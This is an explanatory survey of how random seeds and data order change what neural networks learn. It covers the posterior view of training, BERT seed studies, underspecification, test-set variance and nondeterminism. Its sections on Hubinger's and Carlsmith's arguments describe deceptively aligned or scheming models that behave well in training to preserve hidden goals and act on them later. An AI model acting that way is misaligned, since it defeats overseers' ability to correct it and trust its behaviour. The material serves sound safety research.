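# Path dependence of neural network training across random seeds and data orderings

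## What it means to treat a trained model as a draw from a fixed distribution

Path dependence in neural network training is the sensitivity of the final model's behaviour to the details and course of training. Two teams can train the same network design on the same data with the same settings and get models that do equally well on familiar test questions but behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Researchers in AI safety care how often this happens because they leave the course of training out of some of their arguments about future AI systems. In those arguments, they assume that the network's design and the training data fix a probability for each possible outcome, and that a training run draws one outcome from that distribution.

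### Runs, seeds and inductive bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image, and computes an output, such as a label for the image. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs match the known answers in a collection of examples. The loss is a single number that measures the mismatch, and it falls towards zero as the outputs get closer to the right answers.

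Most training procedures use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant to lower the loss. The computer takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch fastest, makes the change, and moves on to the next batch. A training run is one execution of this procedure, from starting weights to final weights.

A training run is random in several ways. The starting weights are random numbers, and the program shuffles the training examples to set the data order, the sequence in which the run uses them. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step. A random number generator makes all of these choices, and a single number, the random seed, determines its output. Changing only the seed therefore gives a different run and different final weights. The differences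 between models trained with the same recipe but different seeds are called run-to-run variation.

Networks with different weights can behave identically, since many settings of the weights compute the same function. When their behaviour does differ, it matters whether it differs on in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, or on out-of-distribution inputs, which do not. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk on AI safety, gives an example credited to Ajeya Cotra. A model learns to tell apart two classes of object, one shape that is always blue and another that is always red, and then the colours are swapped. A model that had learned the colours and one that had learned the shapes would give identical answers throughout training but disagree about every object after the swap. Hubinger says the network always turns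 out to have learned the colours. The training data fit both solutions equally well, so the preference for colour must come from something else. Whatever makes a training procedure favour one such solution over another is called its inductive bias.

### The posterior formula

To calculate with inductive bias, one can write it as a prior, a probability distribution over the functions a network could compute, fixed before any data come in. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define it through the starting weights. Engineers pick those at random from some simple distribution, typically a bell curve. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute some function, so a distribution over weights brings with it a distribution over functions. Write θ for the weights, M(θ) for the function that the network computes with them, and P_par(θ) for the distribution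 of starting weights. The prior of a function f is then

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[M(\theta) = f]\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. In words, P(f) is the chance that an untrained network with random weights happens to compute f. These chances are very unequal: Mingard and colleagues point to earlier theory and experiments in which simple functions, those with a short description, get far more of the prior than complicated ones.

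Now bring in a training set S, a list of inputs with their correct labels. A function fits S if it gets every label right. Throw out the functions that do not fit, and rescale the rest so that their probabilities sum to one. The result is the posterior:

$$P(f \mid S) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g)} & \text{if } f \text{ fits } S \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

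*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AIs would fake good behaviour during training, describes a procedure that draws random weights from the starting distribution until a draw performs as well on the training data as the trained model did. This amounts to Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for weights that perform that well and 0 for all others. Nobody trains networks this way, but the hypothesis is that SGD arrives at each function about as often as the procedure would.

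As a small example of how the formula works, suppose that the training set contains blue squares in class A and red circles in class B, and that the prior gives weight to just three rules that label all of them correctly. The prior masses are invented.

| Rule | Label for a blue circle | Label for a red square | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: A if blue | A | B | 0.006 | 0.60 |
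| Shape: A if square | B | A | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Either: A if blue or square | A | A | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The three priors add up to 0.010. The other 0.990 of the prior belongs to functions that mislabel at least one training example, so conditioning on the data removes it. Dividing each surviving mass by 0.010 gives the last column. The proportions among the survivors, 6 to 3 to 1, are the same after training as before. Adding one red square with the label A to the training set would eliminate the colour rule, leaving the shape rule with 0.003/0.004, or 75%, and the "either" rule with 25%. Adding more blue squares and red circles would not change any of the probabilities.

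The formula has no term for the data order, the seed, or what the network had learned halfway through training. S is an unordered set that only rules out functions. Leaving these factors out makes the outcome of training much simpler to predict, but it is also the part of the account most open to doubt.

### Why arguments about deception need a prior

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training for instrumental reasons while pursuing another goal. For instance, it might comply so that training leaves its goal unchanged, then act on that goal once it has the opportunity. Hubinger starts from the premise that such a model and an honest one can behave identically during training. In that case, observing their training behaviour cannot distinguish them, just as testing on only blue squares and red circles cannot distinguish the colour rule from the shape rule.

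Put this into the formula. Let D stand for all the deceptive functions that fit S, and H for all the honest ones. Each has a likelihood of 1, and the denominator is the same for both groups, so it cancels:

$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(H \mid S)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(H)}$$

The odds are the same before and after training, so anyone arguing that training will or will not produce a deceptive model must either make a claim about the prior or explain why the prior is the wrong thing to look at.

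Hubinger measures the ratio in bits, or doublings. He thinks the odds favour deception and describes the field as "some number of bits underwater". Ten bits would mean odds of about a thousand to one, which he calls a fairly good position because training an ensemble of models might make up the difference. Ten thousand bits would mean a ratio with more than three thousand digits, and might require a fundamental change in how people train models. He does not claim to know which figure is nearer the truth.

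People who reason from a prior disagree about whether it favours deceptive or honest models. Hubinger uses a counting argument to make the case for deception. An honest model must have the particular goal its developers intended, and specifying that goal takes information. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, since any of them gives it a reason to behave well for now, so there are more deceptive models, and the simplest of them is simpler than the honest one. Hubinger acknowledges that a deceptive model must also work out, as it runs, that good behaviour serves its goal, which takes extra computation. A bias towards fast computation would therefore favour honest models, but he doubts it will help much, because the pressure to build more capable models pushes towards larger and slower ones. Carlsmith weighs the same two considerations and guesses that the extra computation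 counts against deceptive models more than simplicity counts in their favour.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay from the AI Optimists blog, rejects the counting step. A commenter on the essay derived a prior by feeding random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer, which gives short programs exponentially more weight than long ones. One of the essayists saw no reason to expect reasoning about Turing machines to carry over to neural networks. The prior that Mingard and colleagues define avoids that objection because it starts from the network's own weights. But it offers no practical way to compare the total probability of a large model's deceptive functions with that of its honest ones, so the two sides still argue about simplicity in general.

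### Hubinger's two cases

All of this assumes that training behaves like a draw from a prior. Hubinger did not take that for granted. He called inductive biases "really confusing" and worked through his argument about deception under each of two accounts of them that he found plausible.

In his high path-dependence case, runs can converge to very different models, depending on the path each takes through the space of possible models. Predicting the outcome requires asking which internal structures must exist before others can form, how many steps lead to a given kind of model, and how much each step improves performance. He cited three pieces of evidence. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, many times on the same data and found that the copies sometimes generalised very differently. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a reward, runs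 with identical set-ups sometimes learn the task and sometimes fail. Because repeated runs give different scores, a researcher who reports only the best of several runs can make a method look better than it is.

In his low path-dependence case, similar training processes converge to essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on, so one needs to know only the data and the general bias to predict the solution. His first piece of evidence was grokking, in which a network trained on an arithmetic task does badly on new sums for a very long time and then learns the exact algorithm, apparently regardless of what it was doing before. His second was a finding by Mingard and colleagues that how often SGD finds a function is similar to the function's posterior probability.

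Grokking is weaker evidence for a built-in preference for simplicity than it first looks. At an earlier version of the talk, a listener suggested that it might instead come from a tiny gradient left over from the network's remaining uncertainty about its answers. After asking a graduate student who studies grokking, the listener reported that the effect disappears without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Hubinger said that this was his understanding too, and counted it as some evidence for the preference. When pressed, he suggested that weight decay might enforce the preference, but thought the strongest hypothesis might be that without it there is too little gradient for anything to happen. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 physics conference abstract, compares networks that learned by grokking with networks that learned by steady improvement on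 three simple tasks, including modular addition, where grokking was first observed. Going by the title, the two routes produce the same features but encode them differently, which fits neither of Hubinger's cases neatly.

At the time he leaned "a little bit towards low path dependence" and thought both cases "very live possibilities". When a listener asked about cases in between, he said there was a whole continuum and he had picked the two ends to make the analysis tractable. He made the same forecast for both. He argued that with high path dependence, the route to deception is short. In his account, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal early in training. Correcting them takes many small steps with diminishing returns, whereas extending them into long-term goals takes one simple change. After that change, a model that understands its training has its own reason to perform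 as well as it can.

### Path dependence and closed-form bias

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to "the details of the training process and training dynamics". When path dependence is at its maximum, the outcome depends strongly on which circuits (small working parts of the network) form early. These circuits vary between runs, and later training never deletes them. When path dependence is at its minimum, the outcome is consistent across runs and similar set-ups, and late training often replaces early circuits with better ones.

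They call an inductive bias closed-form if one can tell which of two finished solutions training is more likely to produce just by inspecting them. The prior P(f) is one such bias, and a rule that counts the parts of each circuit and favours the smaller is another. Without a closed form, one has to predict the run step by step, with one rule for which circuits form in the first tenth of training, another for what forms next given those circuits, and so on to the end.

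Hebbar and Hubinger group eight properties under path dependence, including variance across seeds, sensitivity to small changes in the set-up, how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and whether a closed form exists. They say these properties might vary separately and "hypothesize without proof" that they are correlated. They are "mostly agnostic" about whether real training has high or low path dependence. One reader replied that there may be no single answer, since some training processes are probably far more path dependent than others. The reader added that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high path dependence, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

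### Three claims under one name

Carlsmith thinks the bundle causes confusion. He separates whether a new random start would change the result from whether it matters that SGD has to build a model in a certain order. It helps to go further and separate three claims.

- **Runs differ.** Models from the same recipe and different seeds behave differently.
- **History matters.** The result depends on the order in which a run meets its examples or acquires its abilities, so that a different order would lead predictably somewhere else.
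- **The assumed prior is wrong.** Over many runs, the frequencies of the results depart from the posterior that the prior implies.

Differences between runs are not enough to rule out a fixed posterior, because two draws from the same posterior can also differ. In the example with squares and circles, two independent draws agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so two runs that sampled perfectly from the posterior would disagree more often than not. Variation is evidence against a prior only when that prior implies that runs should rarely differ. If the colour rule had 99.9% of the posterior probability, two draws would disagree at most about 0.2% of the time, and a few disagreements in twenty runs would be hard to explain.

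A run's history, such as the order of its training data, can affect which rule it learns even when the overall frequencies match the posterior exactly. Suppose that half of all shuffles put striking colours early, and that runs with these shuffles learn the colour rule 90% of the time, the shape rule 5% and a third rule 5%. The other runs learn the three rules 30%, 55% and 15% of the time. Averaged over random shuffles, the frequencies are 60%, 30% and 10%, which match the posterior. Yet an engineer who chose the order deliberately could raise the chance of the shape rule from 5% to 55%, an effect that the posterior does not predict.

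The prior can also be wrong when every run agrees. If a thousand runs with different seeds and data orders all ended in the shape rule, there would be no variation to explain and no sign that history mattered, but a posterior that gave that rule 30% would be wrong. Another fixed distribution, with nearly all its mass on the shape rule, would describe the runs well. Carlsmith notes a related possibility, that a process always gives the same result but would have given a different one if SGD could have skipped straight to an end state.

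Testing the prior therefore requires measuring frequencies over many training runs. Mingard and colleagues distinguish the posterior from the probability that the optimiser reaches f when it starts from random weights and trains until every training label is right. To estimate this probability, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment on tasks with two possible labels, and counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a finite test set.

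Sorted this way, Hubinger's evidence supports less than his two headings suggest. The BERT copies, the unreliable reinforcement learning and the shifting test scores all show that runs differ. Carlsmith points out that these findings are compatible with the results of Mingard and colleagues, which Hubinger files under the opposite heading. They conflict in Hubinger's scheme because his low path-dependence case assumes both that the bias is fixed and that it allows only one outcome. The BERT result bears only on the second assumption. Grokking shows that runs reach the same result, but that result might still depend on the order in which SGD has to build the parts of the solution.

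Carlsmith guesses that the path SGD takes matters. As evidence, he points to cases in which a model's overall performance depends on the order of the tasks it trains on. He also compares training with evolution, which has to proceed by small steps and has apparently had great difficulty producing wheels. He thinks scheming, his word for deception in pursuit of power, is more likely if the path matters. He expects a direct comparison of finished models to favour the honest ones, so he thinks a schemer is most likely to arise when a run finds a suitable goal early and gets stuck there.

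## How differently identically trained models behave on unfamiliar inputs

### One hundred copies of BERT

The BERT result that Hubinger cited comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, and fine-tuned it 100 times on the same task, starting from the same copy each time. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training that adapts such a model to a particular job.

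The task was natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training examples came from MNLI, a collection of such pairs from many kinds of text.

Every run started with the same BERT weights, which then changed during fine-tuning. A small final layer, the classifier, was added to BERT to produce labels. The runs differed only in the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

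The 100 models behaved very similarly on new MNLI pairs, all scoring between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 models got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One such shortcut, lexical overlap, is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This gives the right answer for "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him", but the wrong one for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS contains pairs of both sorts, and it merges contradiction and neutral into a single label, "non-entailment", so random guessing would score 50%.

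The models disagreed most on pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The table gives the worst, average and best accuracy across runs on each type of pair.

| Type of pair | Premise → hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
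| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

One model got every swapped pair wrong, while another trained the same way got two thirds of them right. This difference could not be predicted from their MNLI scores.

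HANS has six main categories, and McCoy and colleagues describe the other five as reasonably consistent. In three of them a shortcut gives the right answer, and every run scored at least 93%. In the other two a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the runs were consistent because nearly all of them used it, averaging 5% and 13% accuracy. The passive sentences in the table are stable for the same reason. Accuracy still varied a lot on some finer types within the consistent categories. For example, it ranged from 14% to 70% on pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", where the first sentence does not entail the second.

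McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve, and that weak inductive biases do not favor any one of them. The minimum a run reaches would then be close to arbitrary. As remedies, they suggest models with stronger biases and training sets that cover more kinds of sentences.

The good and bad copies also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 on lexical overlap and spliced pairs of them together, feeding the output of one model's early layers into another's later layers. Splicing at an early layer barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. Splicing more than about three quarters of the way through reduced it when a good copy was joined to a bad one, but not when both came from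 the same group. The runs therefore seem to build similar early layers and diverge near the end. This agrees with an analysis of the loss landscape that placed the two groups in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Splicing revealed the difference using only ordinary MNLI sentences, even though the copies' accuracy on those sentences does not.

### Underspecification

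In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on new data from the training source. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because the pipeline has no way to select the one its users want.

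Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the wrong solution scores best on the training data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse, and every well-trained run should learn to rely on it. In an underspecified pipeline, a model without a given defect would score just as well, so repeated runs may differ in whether they have it. Retraining with new seeds therefore helps to tell the two failures apart.

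A simple epidemic model shows how models that fit the same data can make different predictions beyond it. Its two parameters are β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.8 and D = 2 and one with β = 0.35 and D = 20 both grow at 0.3 a day, so both fit the same early data. But the model predicts that at the peak, about 8% of the population is infected at once with the first disease and about 58% with the second.

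D'Amour and colleagues fitted a model of this kind by gradient descent and found that the initial guess for D determined the forecast. When they drew the guesses from a different distribution, the distribution of forecasts changed too. The distribution of initial guesses therefore acts much like the prior in the posterior formula.

They looked for underspecification in real systems by retraining each one several times with small changes, usually just a new seed, and checking that the copies did equally well on ordinary held-out data. Then they ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Some score subgroups of the data separately, some use inputs from a changed source, such as a different camera, and some alter an input in a way that should not matter and check whether the output changes. They counted variation as evidence of underspecification if it was large, could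 not be predicted from the ordinary score, and reflected systematic differences between the models. They consider the method conservative because changing the seed explores only a few of the models that a pipeline could return.

One test used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Fifty networks that differed only in seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened copies, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A network's accuracy on clean images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. The test also included a much larger network, pretrained on a far bigger image collection and fine-tuned 30 times. Its accuracy varied less on pixelated images, with a standard deviation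 of 0.8 points, but more on low-contrast images, at 1.9 points against 0.8 for the smaller network.

Their clinical case is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in hospital patients. It learned from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and every six hours it estimates a patient's risk over the next 48 hours. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests for creatinine. They order most of these tests routinely in the morning, so an evening test often means someone is already worried. The time of a test therefore depends on the hospital's routines as well as the patient's kidneys, and a model that relied on it could fail in a hospital with different routines.

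D'Amour and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their seed, after shifting the patients' records to other times of day and removing blood tests outside a basic panel. With early-morning readings moved to the afternoon, one model withdrew 1,400 warnings and issued 394 new ones, while the other withdrew 1,206 and issued 764. Only 423 of the withdrawn warnings and 103 of the new ones were common to both. The changes affected only about half a percent of the early-morning readings, but they mostly involved different patients or times in the two models.

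The training data had not forced either model to use the clock. A version trained without the time stamp scored 36.8 on the researchers' measure of accuracy, against 34.6 to 36.6 for the models that had it. However, the researchers could still predict the time of day from that version's internal state with 85% accuracy.

Some of the differences the researchers found may be due to chance. Scores from ten identically trained classifiers for skin conditions seemed to vary more on some skin types than overall. Small groups give noisy scores, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels at random to see how much variation would appear by chance. Chance could easily explain the result for skin type II (p = 0.29). It was a less plausible explanation for type IV (p = 0.03), though the researchers had tested four groups and called the analysis exploratory.

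### Separating real differences from a small test set

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) examines how much of the variation between runs would remain if the test set were infinitely large. Two equally good models can get different scores on a test set, just as two equally good students can get different marks on a short exam.

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. If some seeds really produced better models, runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

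The same pattern held for individual images. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Each run behaves as if it had a fixed chance of classifying each of the 10,000 images correctly, independent of the others and dependent on how hard the image is. Some runs get more images right than others by chance, without being better classifiers.

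This gives a way to estimate the real variation. Write n for the number of test examples, err_S(h) for the error rate of model h on the whole test set, and err_i(h) for its error on example i, which is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Var is the variance over repeated runs. Jordan proved that the following quantity is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the models' true error rates:

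$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathrm{err}_S(h)\big) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathrm{err}_i(h)\big)\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the observed variance in test scores, and the second is the variance that independent coin flips would produce. The difference must come from models that are better or worse across many examples at once. For CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, while coin flips would give 0.145. The square root of the difference between their squares is about 0.03 points.

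Jordan then fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task with two labels and 1,725 test examples. In the table, the middle column for the two BERT rows comes from rearranging the formula.

| Standard deviation between runs, in percentage points | Observed on the test set | Expected from independent errors | Estimated real variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |
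| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

Test-set noise is about the same for BERT-base and BERT-large, so it explains almost none of the difference in how much their scores vary across seeds. The variance is about 100 times larger for BERT-large. Picking the best of many seeds barely helps BERT-base, because the top 15% of runs on the validation set beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. The same selection would find a better model for BERT-large.

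Two such similar models can behave so differently because fine-tuning BERT-large on this task is unstable, and test accuracy can vary by more than 15 points between runs. Jordan cites work by Mosbach and colleagues, who suggest raising the learning rate (the size of each update) gradually at the start, training for longer at a lower rate, and correcting a bias in the optimiser. Jordan's recipe began at its highest rate, and Jordan did not try these remedies, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap they would close. A recipe can create real variation by itself. In the CIFAR-10 runs, doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the estimated real variance about fivefold. BERT-large is not unstable on every task. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, every run scored between 83.4% and 84.4%, but accuracy on HANS again varied widely and had almost no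 relation to the MNLI score. Those runs started from five separately pretrained copies, and the pretraining seed also made a difference.

Test-set noise is too small to explain the spread among McCoy's 100 models. If errors were independent, the standard deviation of a score on n examples would be at most 0.5/√n, or 5 points on a test of only 100 sentence pairs. The standard deviation on the swapped sentences was 17 points, so the models must differ in how they treat such sentences.

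Jordan also found that real variation between runs rose as test images moved away from the training data, but did not know why. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test images, 0.071 on a second test set meant to replicate the original, and between 0.18 and 0.26 on three sets of deliberately different images. The largest value was for sketches, where Jordan calculates that every 50 runs will contain on average a pair whose accuracy differs by more than a point. That is still far less than the spread on HANS.

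### Where the variation gathers

One explanation that fits these experiments is that models differ where their training data doesn't favor one behavior over another. Every BERT run was trained to label MNLI pairs correctly, so the runs performed similarly on MNLI. But MNLI contains many entailed pairs that share most of their words and few pairs where relying on that overlap gives the wrong label, so a run could keep or drop the shortcut with little effect on its training loss. The kidney model could likewise use the time of day or ignore it.

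An ambiguous training set makes runs differ only if the network's inductive bias is too weak to determine which solution it learns. Before the BERT experiment, McCoy and other colleagues trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on artificial data that fitted two different rules. For some kinds of network, every copy learned the same rule, while for others, some copies strongly favoured one rule and some the other. Runs also agree in Hubinger's example of coloured shapes, since by his account the network always learns the colours.

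Among identically trained models, performance on one kind of unfamiliar input is also a poor predictor of performance on another. Jordan found a noticeable correlation between only two of the test sets, both of which contain many sketches (R² = 0.14). For every other pair, R² was below 0.01. D'Amour and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between their language stress tests. No seed seems to make a model generalise well overall, so a model that passes one stress test may still fail another. Averaging many models' predictions does not reliably help either. On pixelated images, the combined predictions of all 50 ImageNet networks never beat the best single network. D'Amour and colleagues recommend selecting models by the behaviour an application needs.

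BERT is small and old by current standards. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for large language models fine-tuned with five seeds on two standard sets of language tasks. The variance in accuracy reached 18.2 on RTE, a small inference task, and 12.8 on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, which are standard deviations of about 4.3 and 3.6 points. The paper found no sign that seed 42 works better than others, as folklore has it. But these ordinary benchmarks don't test models on changed inputs, and independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points on a test of 100 questions. Without Jordan's correction, it is hard to say how much of this variation is real.

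*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) provides a closer parallel. The researchers adapted a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. They ran the same recipe with three seeds, and the seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or recipe that they tested. They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Yet all three models always reasoned in Greek, and the average length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The models differed in how often they left out the answer line that the prompt asked for, from 3% to 41% of the time. The researchers call the recipe "reasoning-only". If its examples showed the reasoning but not the final answer, the models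 varied where their training constrained them least, as BERT did.

Few such comparisons exist for large models because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out, each run is expensive. Three seeds can show that runs differ, but they are too few to show reliably how bad the worst run might be. If one run in ten had a dangerous habit, there would be a 73% chance that none of three runs had it, and a 59% chance that none of five did. A hundred runs would almost certainly include at least one with the habit, but researchers would find it only if they tested for it.

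## How two copies of the same training run drift apart

The 100 BERT runs differed in only small ways, but the finished models gave very different results on some unfamiliar sentences. To see how such small differences can grow, we can list everything that could have gone differently in a single training run, then follow two copies of the run after their first difference.

### Where randomness enters a run

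Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list five sources of randomness, four of which a seed fixes: the starting weights, the shuffling of the training examples, random operations inside the network such as dropout, and data augmentation, which randomly alters each example before the network uses it, for instance by flipping or cropping a photograph. A researcher can also give each of these four its own seed and vary one while holding the others constant.

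The fifth source is the hardware, and no seed controls it. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change each time the program runs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive. The order matters because a computer rounds after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real machines keep more digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, the output of a single operation changed by 0.003%.

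Engineers can switch this behaviour off, but doing so slowed the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested by about 15%. The "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software guarantees identical results only on the same machine with the same environment, according to *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a language model whose training outsiders can check step by step. A different model of GPU may order the additions differently. Full control is possible even for large models, since *Taming Bitwise Behavior* describes DeepSeek-V4's training system as deterministic from end to end.

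Rounding differences matter because each step of training builds on the one before. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared runs that were alike except for any rounding differences. The weights diverged within 100 steps on GPUs but were still identical after 10,000 steps on CPUs.

For each source, Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, varying only that source to measure how much it contributes. In a further experiment, shown in the last row of the table, they changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

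| What varied between runs | Does a seed fix it? | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | Yes | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | Yes | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level GPU operations | No | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | In part | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | – | 0.21 | 10.6% |

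The rows are almost the same. The spread in accuracy is weak evidence, because test-set noise of the kind Jordan measured could produce up to about 0.23 points when two runs disagree on 10.7% of 10,000 images. The last column is stronger evidence: rounding noise, or a change in the tenth decimal place of one weight, makes two models disagree on about as many images as different starting weights do. A small language model showed the same pattern. Pairs of runs disagreed on 17.3% of predictions when only the starting weights varied, 17.3% when only dropout and similar operations varied, and 17.7% after the one-bit change.

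In the example that Summers and Dinneen followed step by step, the changed copy and the original differed in accuracy by 0.18 points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. But they finished with nearly equal accuracies of 90.12% and 90.0%.

### Why the order of two updates matters

Data order is the easiest to analyse of the sources of drift that a seed controls, because two updates are enough to show its effect. Let A and B be two batches of examples, and let θ₀ be the current weights. The gradient g_A gives, for each weight, how fast the loss on batch A rises as that weight increases. The curvature matrix H_A, or Hessian, describes how g_A changes as the weights change. One step of SGD on batch A, with step size η, subtracts ηg_A from the weights.

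Take the step on A first. The weights move to θ₀ − ηg_A. The second step uses B's gradient at this new point, which differs from B's gradient at θ₀ because the weights have moved:

$$g_B(\theta_0 - \eta g_A) \approx g_B - \eta H_B\, g_A$$

Subtracting η times this from the weights gives the position after both steps. Swapping the letters gives the position for the other order:

$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A$$

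$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_A\, g_B$$

Everything up to the first power of η is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one line is subtracted from the other:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \left( H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B \right)$$

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this formula for smooth losses, with an error that shrinks as η³, and uses it to choose which of two datasets to train on first. The gap exists because each step changes the slope used for the next step. If neither loss had any curvature, the order would make no difference.

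Here is an example with one weight w, which starts at 0, and a step size of 0.1. Batch A has the loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Batch B has the loss 2(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1 and has four times the curvature of batch A's loss. Their gradients are w − 1 and 4(w + 1).

- **A then B.** At 0, A's gradient is −1, so w moves to 0.1. There B's gradient is 4.4, so w moves to 0.1 − 0.44 = −0.34.
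- **B then A.** At 0, B's gradient is 4, so w moves to −0.4. There A's gradient is −1.4, so w moves to −0.4 + 0.14 = −0.26.

With g_A = −1, g_B = 4, H_A = 1 and H_B = 4, the formula gives a gap of 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 4) = −0.08. The formula is exact here because each loss has constant curvature. For a real network, it is an approximation that improves as the steps get smaller.

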